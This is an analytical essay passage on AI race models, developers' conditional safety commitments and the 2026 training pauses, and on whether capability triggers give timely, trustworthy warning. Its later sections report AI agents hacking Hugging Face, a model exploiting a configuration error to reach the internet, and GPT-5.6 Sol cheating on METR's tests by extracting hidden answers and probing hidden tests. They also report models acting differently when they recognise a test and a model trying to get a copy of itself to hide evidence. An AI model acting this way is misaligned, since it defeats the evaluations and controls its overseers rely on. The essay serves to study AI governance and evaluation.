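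Having information can hurt a planner for a similar reason. If she faces only nature, she can ignore a test result, so a free test cannot leave her worse off. In a conflict it can, because other people may act differently if they know she has taken the test.

Suppose two AI companies can share a market worth 100 equally, or race for it, which would reduce its value to 60. One of them is ahead and has a 90 per cent chance of winning a race, but neither knows which. Each expects 30 from racing and 50 from sharing, so both sign an agreement to share. Now suppose that the first company runs a test that shows whether it is ahead, and the second learns that the test took place but not the result. If the first company is ahead, it expects 54 from racing and refuses to sign. If it is behind, it is willing to sign, but the second company infers from this that it is ahead itself, expects 54 from racing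 and refuses. They race whatever the result, so the test reduces the first company's expected return from 50 to 30. Promising to ignore the result would not help, because the second company has no reason to believe the promise.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer made a related point about insurance in 1971. Two towns on a river can agree to share the losses while neither knows which one the flood will hit, but a perfect forecast would end the agreement.

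### What racing developers know about each other

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found a similar effect in a model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Its system works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams.

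Teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, all choose the same level of safety,

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

up to a maximum of 1. If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team wins, and it cuts its precautions just far enough to make it pointless for the second team to compete. When its lead is $\Delta$, its safety is $\Delta / e$, again up to 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is therefore 70 per cent.

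Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity $e$ | Range of capability $\mu$ | Teams know nothing | Each team knows its own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, because a team that doesn't know it is weak, or that a competitor is close, has less reason to gamble. But the last row shows that when enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know both capabilities than for each to know only its own. When the teams know nothing, having five of them instead of two raises the risk in the first row from 0 to 60 per cent.

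Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, questioned the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Research also involves luck, so in their model of two states the chance that state $i$ beats state $j$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp(-m(k_i - k_j))},$$

where $k$ is capability minus safety and $m$ is how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 60 per cent chance of winning when $m$ is 2, and 98 per cent when $m$ is 20.

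When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they turn out to be far apart but cut their precautions if they turn out to be close. The second effect is larger only when small leads decide the race. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is more dangerous than private information when $m$ is above 6 and safer when it is below. States that know nothing are still at least as safe as states that know only their own capability.

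They illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviets had 4, so accurate information might have slowed the build-up. The public launch of Sputnik in 1957 had the opposite effect. It showed the Americans that they were a close second and led President Eisenhower to speed up a delayed satellite project. These cases are weak evidence for the model because they show how information affected the pace of work, but little about how it affected precautions.

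Researchers also disagree about how a state or company behaves when it falls behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* concludes that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the finding in its title. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the laggards in the experiment still thought they could win.

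An extension by Emery-Xu and colleagues may fit AI better than their basic model. If both the winner's and the loser's tests can cause a disaster, each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but has less control over whether a disaster happens. When both states affect the risk equally, enmity is 1 and neither knows its own capability, each chooses half as much safety as before or, if it had safety to spare, less than the maximum it would otherwise have chosen.

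This matters for a proposal that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made in late 2026. They want developers to adopt common capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each one. They suggest using perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure alongside other tests. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI published its own progress on this measure although it considers the figures competitively sensitive. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that outsiders cannot verify the figures, and that OpenAI's chief scientist admits they are hard to compare between laboratories.

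If every company published comparable figures, each would know how close its competitors were. In the race models, this knowledge is dangerous when competitors are level and a small lead decides the race. But the teams in these models cannot make agreements, and companies can hardly agree on a common threshold without a common measure. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Publication is therefore easier to defend as part of a binding agreement than as a step companies take while waiting for one.

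### Commitments that depend on competitors

AI developers' if-then commitments resemble the triggers in an adaptive plan. If a model reaches a certain capability, the company will apply certain safeguards or stop. Anthropic's original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

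Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 24 February, dropped that general requirement. Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

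The policy still commits Anthropic to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, defined as one that could automate much of AI research. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

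The first commitment looks much like the equilibrium in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leader's caution grows with its lead. If Anthropic is three months ahead and needs six months to make a model safe, the commitment may lapse halfway through that work.

The second commitment gives a single competitor little reason to be careful, because it applies only if all of them are. Suppose there are four competitors and each has adequate safeguards with probability 80 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that all four do is only 41 per cent, and Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each one. No commitment to delay applies when Anthropic is roughly level with its competitors and unsure how careful they are, although the race models predict the most danger in that case.

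In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its commitments don't cover. Anthropic can therefore still pause voluntarily, but competitors can't rely on it to do so.

People disagree about how much the old pledge bound Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the change, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky writes that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A reader commenting on the post objected that the text read as an unconditional promise, and that making it conditional was a massive change. Both points are fair. The pledge could always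 be undone, but breaking it in the middle of a race would have damaged Anthropic's reputation more than revising it beforehand.

Earlier policies already let developers adjust their safeguards in response to competitors. Mengesha notes that Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them, and calls this a relaxation of commitments. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, likewise allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions.

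GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes another of Anthropic's reasons for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a high threshold could oblige the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause, so it had an incentive not to declare it. The Environment Agency has no comparable incentive to under-report the level of the Thames. Removing the automatic pause may make Anthropic's reports more honest, but those reports also commit the company to less.

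### The pauses of 2026

Developers then paused several times without waiting for their competitors. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it intended to release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. Smaller training runs and work on products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI had stopped some of its riskiest work while continuing to compete, much like the company that pays for a first stage.

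OpenAI presents this pause as an example of keeping its commitment to slow or stop. It also introduced a more precise trigger. When its monitoring system flags an agent's behaviour, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they don't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, though not the development of a model. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors, which is a considerable expense for a company competing with rivals.

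In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Earlier in the year, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes by late October.

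OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Nearly two months later, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, days before Anthropic's stock market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, and InfoCom reports that the company described this decision as independent of any security incidents.

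### Eroded triggers or visible harm

One explanation for these events is that competition weakens triggers. This would explain why Anthropic changed its policy and why OpenAI complained that its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. It explains the pause itself less well, because OpenAI paused without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, firms want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they cannot monitor each other well, they enter a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the others will stop first, whereas OpenAI did stop, at least for a few weeks.

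But a few weeks may not be long enough to test this explanation. If a rival has a 10 per cent chance of moving each month, a two-week wait lowers the value of waiting in the project example from 20 to 19, and a six-week wait lowers it to about 17. Acting now is worth only 10. A company that cared only about profit might therefore pause for a few weeks but refuse to pause for nine months, which would lower the value to less than 8.

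The other explanation is that companies pause over harm that they cause and other people can see. Suppose a company loses 8 by pausing. One danger has an expected harm of 100 to the whole world, of which the company would bear 5. Another has an expected harm of 20, of which the company would bear 15 through lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. The company pauses only for the second danger, although the first is five times as bad. This fits OpenAI's pauses, which followed incidents that its own agents caused.

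The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra fits too. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Customers would dislike both faults, so OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons for its decision. Anthropic's six-week delay may be an exception if it really was unconnected with any incident, but it is hard to count the delay as evidence for either explanation without knowing Anthropic's reasons.

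The two explanations are compatible. Companies may stop for weeks over visible harm they have caused, but refuse to stop for months over a shared danger that has not yet hurt anyone. The events of 2026 support the first half of this fairly well. The evidence for the second half is policy texts, which show what companies promise but not what they would do. A government relying on companies' triggers would therefore have some reason to expect them to work after an accident, but much less reason to expect them to prevent the first one.

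Governments may have more reason than companies to pause before anything has gone wrong, because a country would bear far more of the harm from a catastrophe than a company would. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries that choose between pausing completely and racing with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. The model does not settle whether either country would believe that the other had stopped.

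The most informative case would be a company that reaches a published trigger before any accident, with a competitor close behind and months of work needed to make the model safe. If the company stopped for as long as the work took, that would be strong evidence against the claim that competition erodes triggers. If it moved the threshold, reinterpreted the test or resumed early because a competitor was catching up, that would support the claim. Researchers would need to know about both the triggers companies obeyed and the ones they ignored, but companies have little reason to announce the ones they ignored. A response registry could record when a model reached a trigger, how close the nearest competitor was, whether anyone had been harmed and how long the company stopped.

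Such cases will be rare, so researchers could also study the race in an experiment. Players would develop a risky technology and decide when to pause. Researchers would vary whether the nearest competitor was close or far behind, and whether accidents hurt only the player responsible or everyone equally. If players paused less when the competitor was close, whoever bore the harm, competition would be the main problem, and common standards might help. If they paused readily when accidents would hurt only themselves but rarely when accidents would hurt everyone, governments could get more caution by making companies liable for the harm they cause to others.

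## Whether warning signs come early enough and can be trusted

A company or government that intends to obey its triggers can still act too late. The trigger may leave too little time for the prepared step, or the measurement behind it may be wrong. Neither problem is severe on the Thames, where a trigger 15 centimetres below the dangerous level can leave 30 years to build a barrier, and a tide gauge's reading doesn't depend on who is looking at it.

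### Triggers for something that doubles

Some measures of AI grow by a constant factor, while the sea rises by a roughly constant amount. If a capability doubles every $T$ months, becomes dangerous at the level $D$, and the prepared step has a lead time of $L$ months, the step must begin when the capability reaches

$$D \cdot 2^{-L/T}.$$

If capability doubles every four months and a law takes a year, the trigger has to be set at one eighth of the dangerous level. If the law takes two years, the trigger has to be one sixty-fourth, and officials would have to ask for a law against something that had shown less than 2 per cent of the capability they feared.

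The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how fast models are improving at cyberattacks. It estimates how long each task in a set would take a human expert, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that the estimated doubling time for this length fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. The evaluator METR does similar work on software tasks, and AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results, or four months with Mythos Preview included.

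The table shows where the trigger would sit, as a share of the dangerous level, for three of these doubling times.

| Doubling time | Lead time of 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 92% | 59% | 35% | 13% |
| 4.7 months | 86% | 41% | 17% | 3% |
| 4 months | 84% | 35% | 13% | 2% |

A planner who needed a year's warning and trusted the November estimate would have set the trigger at 35 per cent. At the February rate, the capability would have risen from 35 per cent to the dangerous level in seven months, leaving the planner five months short. The Environment Agency, by contrast, had more than a decade to correct its underestimate of a lead time.

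Mistakes about the dangerous level itself matter less. Nobody knows how long a task a model would have to be able to complete to be dangerous, but if two advisers' estimates differ by a factor of two, their dates differ by only one doubling time, or about four months. They may well be able to agree on when to start work without agreeing on the dangerous level.

The doubling times are uncertain. AISI calls its exponential curve an imperfect model, not a prediction. If progress slowed, a trigger at one eighth would go off years too early. The tests are also becoming too easy. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limits how much text a model may process on each task, because without the limit the success rates are too high to calculate a task length.

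Monitoring only new releases would miss some changes in capability. AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview on two simulated attacks against small, undefended company networks. It completed one of them in six out of ten attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in three out of ten.

### How long a law takes

The European Union's AI Act dates from August 2024, and its duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. If the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months, it would double four times in the 16 months to the first of those new dates, so a trigger set for the original date would have been 16 times too high. The comparison is rough, because the duties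 cover uses such as hiring, where harm need not grow with task length, but the delay shows that a lead time can grow after the work has started.

A government also has to recognise a warning when it gets one. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares four prominent frameworks for governing AI from the United States, China and the EU. All four can change, but none specifies what information would lead to a change. Kolt and colleagues do not think this is necessarily a defect, since detailed rules cannot anticipate everything. That may be right, but time officials spend arguing over what a test result means adds to the lead time, and two months of argument would mean setting the trigger about 30 per cent lower.

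### Whether the analysis can be done in months

Deep-uncertainty studies have often taken years. The Thames project took six, and the Environment Agency did not publish the plan until 2012. The US government's study of supply and demand on the Colorado River, for which RAND carried out an RDM analysis, ran from 2010 to 2012. A sea rising 5 millimetres a year gains 30 millimetres during a six-year study, but an AI capability that doubles every four months grows more than 500-fold in just three years. By the end of a study that long, the models it analysed would no longer be in use.

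COVID-19 was a faster-moving problem, and people reacted to both the disease and the rules. *Robust Decision Making in Health Policy* (2022), a dissertation from RAND's graduate school, says that uncertainty about immunity, new variants and behaviour kept modellers from forecasting more than a few weeks ahead. On 4 May 2020, about two months after California began issuing emergency orders, RAND (2020) released a free tool that estimated how five sets of restrictions would affect health and income.

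Nascimento de Lima, Lempert and colleagues (2021), in *Reopening California*, then built an RDM study on the same models. California had adopted a plan in August 2020 that tightened or relaxed restrictions in each county mainly according to the number of new cases. The researchers represented plans of this kind with a simple rule. If $p$ is the share of people infected and $x$ is the state's level of caution, the level of restrictions is

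$$1 + \min(1000\,x\,p,\; 5),$$

where 1 means no restrictions and 6 means closed schools and an order to stay at home. With a caution of 6, close to California's, the strictest level applies once one person in 1,200 is infected. With a caution of 24, it applies at one in 4,800.

The researchers tested 78 plans, some that kept the level of caution constant and others that relaxed it on a set date or as vaccination spread. They ran each plan through 20,000 possible futures, which combined 100 versions of the model that fitted California's record with 200 sets of assumptions about matters such as vaccine hesitancy and new variants. They carried out the 1.56 million runs on a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory.

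They compared the plans by regret, using the level that a plan stayed within in three quarters of the futures.

| Plan | Regret in deaths per 100,000 people | Regret in days under restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Caution of 24 throughout | 0 | 252 |
| Caution of 24, halved on 10 March 2021 | 4 | 229 |
| Caution of 24, relaxed as vaccination spread | 10 | 222 |
| Caution of 6 throughout | 12 | 238 |
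| Caution of 6, halved on 10 March 2021 | 24 | 211 |

A constant caution of 6 was worse on both measures than starting at 24 and halving it in March. Plans that kept caution constant generally did worse than plans that changed it, except at the strictest and loosest extremes. The researchers attribute this mainly to vaccination, which reached the most vulnerable people first, so the same number of cases led to fewer deaths. People planning for AI could face a similar change. If companies fixed most of the weaknesses in their software, an AI with a given level of skill at cyberattacks would be less dangerous, and a fixed trigger would be too strict.

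The study was fast compared with planning for the Thames. The model used data up to 25 December 2020, and Nascimento de Lima and colleagues issued a working paper about four months later, in April 2021. That is one doubling at the current AI rate. But they already had a model, a well-tested theory of how diseases spread, and ten months of records on how restrictions had worked. Analysts of an AI crisis would probably have none of these.

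It was still too slow for California. *Reopening Under Uncertainty* (Nascimento de Lima, Vardavas and colleagues, 2022) recounts that on 4 March 2021 the state replaced its fixed thresholds with ones tied to vaccination. On 6 April it announced that it would reopen fully on 15 June if it met two conditions (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom Outlines the State's Next Step in the COVID-19 Pandemic Recovery*, 2021). The journal version of the study came out in October, four months after the state had retired the system it tested. The researchers found that California's revised plan had the features of a good one, but they do not claim that the state used their work. Private donors and a dissertation award funded the study. Other states and countries could still have learned from it.

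The researchers also varied how willing people would be to get vaccinated and how they would behave afterwards, but the people in the model did not become more careful when cases rose. That reaction matters most for a comparison with AI. Nascimento de Lima and colleagues say that such responses "might even dominate model dynamics", and that they knew of no comprehensive model of behaviour they could apply with confidence.

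A model that leaves out voluntary caution can overstate the effect of restrictions. Suppose each infected person would infect 1.5 others, and that this falls to 0.9 after the state imposes restrictions. If people had already become careful enough to bring the number down to about 1.1, the restrictions account for only a third of the fall, but in the model they would account for all of it. So the best example of a fast study is evidence that analysts can finish in months, but not that they can include a response rule in that time.

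AI itself may speed up the work. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) designed a procedure in which researchers use a language model to turn people's descriptions of a problem into a first simulation. The language model lists the goals, options and uncertainties, suggests other points of view, combines everything into one model and writes the code. In tests on two hypothetical problems, lake pollution and a wind-power company's bidding in an electricity market, ChatGPT 5.2 produced acceptable models after a few rounds of human checking.

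The lake problem is a standard exercise with published code, which the language model may have seen in training. The electricity problem is better evidence, because earlier researchers had modelled it in different ways. But drafting a model is only part of a study. If a six-month study includes two months of drafting and the procedure cuts those to two weeks, the study still takes four and a half months. Officials must still agree on goals, and somebody must still find out how a rival would respond. The time saved is useful, but analysts can gain more by building and testing a model before a crisis, as RAND in effect had done by the end of 2020.

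### When the thing being measured reacts to the test

A trigger that comes early enough is still no use if the measurement behind it is wrong. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work designed to reveal the hidden tests that METR would use to score it.

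METR's estimate depends on how it scores these attempts, and so does any trigger based on that estimate. Suppose a government considers a model dangerous once it can complete a month of work, about 160 hours. If the government needs a year to prepare and the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, the trigger is 20 hours.

| How METR scores cheating | Estimated task length | 95% interval | Position relative to the trigger |
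|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | About three months below it |
| By discarding the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | About seven months past it |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Past the dangerous level itself |

The highest estimate is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, or about 18 months of progress. Even under the standard method, the interval spans a year. A government using this measure could not tell whether to wait, start drafting its law, or declare an emergency.

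METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It concludes from OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend that the model is not far ahead of others. That is sensible for a single model, but an evaluator who uses the trend to decide between readings will tend to miss a break in the trend, when a warning matters most.

How to score cheating depends on what the trigger is for. If a government wants to know whether a model can do long software projects properly, counting an exploit as a failure makes sense. If it worries about models breaking into computer systems, finding the exploit is part of the ability it fears. RDM analysts can also treat the scoring method as another uncertainty and look for steps worth taking under all three estimates. A small step, such as drafting the law, might qualify, but a drastic one, such as halting training, probably would not.

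A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that they had trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions such as secretly breaking rules. The rate of these actions in tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often showed that they recognised the tests, and the models took fewer covert actions when they did. Part of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use. METR likewise observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

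METR found it reassuring that this misbehaviour was easy to see, since it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A clean result is therefore hard to use as a signpost. Suppose 30 per cent of models have a serious hidden fault, and testers miss the fault in 10 per cent of those. A model that passes then has about a 4 per cent chance of having the fault. If models get better at hiding the fault and testers miss it in 60 per cent of cases, that chance rises to about 20 per cent.

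Developers can distort readings too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. If all 27 had been equally good and chance typically moved each score by 10 points, the highest score would have been about 20 points too high.

A company that wants a high score on a public ranking may want a low one on a test that would oblige it to adopt expensive safeguards. It could test its model with a low token limit and honestly report that the model had not reached the trigger for those safeguards. AISI allows models 2.5 million tokens for each of its shorter tasks but up to 100 million for its simulated network attacks, and it thinks recent models would do even better with more.

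Outside testers reduce this problem if they are independent. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication because METR had used confidential information. METR says it understood the review to be about confidentiality and changed none of its conclusions. But it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Triggers that are harder to game

Supporters of adaptive plans can reply that a trigger could be based on training computation instead of a test score, since a model cannot change how much computation its developers used to train it. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Kolt and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, a trigger that gives a year's warning would sit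 at a fifth to a quarter of the dangerous level, which is easier to work with than an eighth.

But the amount of training computation needed to produce a dangerous model falls as methods improve. If developers need only a third as much each year to reach the same capability, a threshold that is right today will be three times too high in a year. Developers can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when people use it, which a limit on training does not count. Crossing a computation threshold is therefore a good reason to inspect a model, but weak evidence that it is dangerous.

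Incidents happen in the real world, so they avoid the problem of artificial tests, but they come late. RAND's COVID-19 researchers faced the same choice. Hospital admissions and deaths depend less than case counts on how many people get tested, but Nascimento de Lima and colleagues point out that they come long after infection, and that deaths are too rare to guide small communities. If serious AI incidents come to light six months after models become capable of causing them, and the law takes a year, the government needs 18 months of warning. It would have to set the trigger at about one twenty-third of the dangerous level, where there may be no serious incidents to count.

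Counts of rare events are also unreliable warning signs. Suppose a government acts if it sees four or more serious incidents in a year. If the underlying rate is two a year, the government will respond to a false alarm in about one year in seven. If the rate doubles to four, the government will still fail to act in more than two years out of five. Companies may also fail to report incidents, although a legal duty to report and protection for employees who report them would help.

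Combining signposts would help if they failed for different reasons. A government could inspect a model because of how much computation it used, test it during the inspection, and require less evidence before acting if an incident had occurred. It would gain much less from three test scores that came from the same developer.

### Preparing before the warning

A government can avoid relying on very early triggers by shortening the lead time. Suppose it passes the law and hires the inspectors in advance, so that only the order to stop remains and the lead time falls from a year to a month. With a doubling time of four months, the trigger rises from 13 to 84 per cent of the dangerous level. This is the best reply to the argument from speed, and it fits the capability-based planning pilot, which set no triggers but listed what governments would need.

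California's response to COVID-19 shows that an adaptive plan can work on something faster than AI if officials already have the power to act. Infections can double in days, but the state had relied on emergency orders since March 2020 and did not need a new law whenever cases rose. It measured each county weekly and could change the restrictions accordingly. When the state reopened, the governor ended the stay-at-home order and the county system together, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *As California Fully Reopens* (2021). RAND's comparison with plans that started more cautiously suggests that the system was far from perfect, but the speed of the virus was not the reason it fell short.

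Preparation also makes measurement errors less harmful, though it does not remove them. With a lead time of a month, the trigger in the GPT-5.6 Sol example would be about 135 hours instead of 20. Two of METR's three estimates for the model would then be below the trigger, but if the highest estimate were right, the government would already be too late.

Some preparations will not last. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report on their models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. An agency that had relied on those reports for warnings would have had to start again after 15 months. Powers set out in law are more durable, but they take longer to obtain, which gives opponents more time to organise.

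Kolt and colleagues go further and argue that regulators should sometimes act on incomplete evidence, for example when early results from a safety test suggest a dangerous capability. When a risk spreads exponentially, they say, the harm from delay often multiplies while the downsides of acting early only add up. The case for a measure can also weaken with time, as it does for border closures once a virus is inside the country. Their argument is strong if regulators have good reason to expect exponential harm, but the parties often disagree about whether they do. The argument works best for measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as an extra inspection, and much less well for a ban that might last for years.

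### Testing the warnings

Researchers could test triggers against the past by taking each date for which AISI or METR had published an estimate, setting a trigger using only what was known at the time, and counting the months until models reached the level chosen as dangerous. AISI's revision of its estimate from eight months to 4.7 suggests that planners would often have had less time than they expected. If the warnings still left as much time as a response would realistically need in nearly every case, the objection about speed would be much weaker.

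Governments could measure lead times with unannounced drills. An official would declare that a model had reached a trigger, and observers would record how long the responsible agency took to find the right people, confirm its powers and have the computers shut down. To test whether a shorter analysis is good enough, a government could give one team three months and another a year to study the same AI policy, with language models available to both. The shorter study would be good enough if both teams recommended the same plan. If the slower team recommended a different plan because it had learned how companies would respond, the shorter study would have missed the most important part of the analysis.

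It is harder to check whether test scores reveal all that a model can do, but developers could give outside evaluators 20 versions of a model, ten of them secretly trained to hide an ability that the developers had already measured. Evaluators who guessed would sort 15 or more correctly only about once in 50 attempts. If the evaluators did no better than guessing, governments should not base triggers on test scores alone. If they did well, the result would be less conclusive, because a model that had learned by itself to hide an ability might be harder to catch than one trained to hide it.
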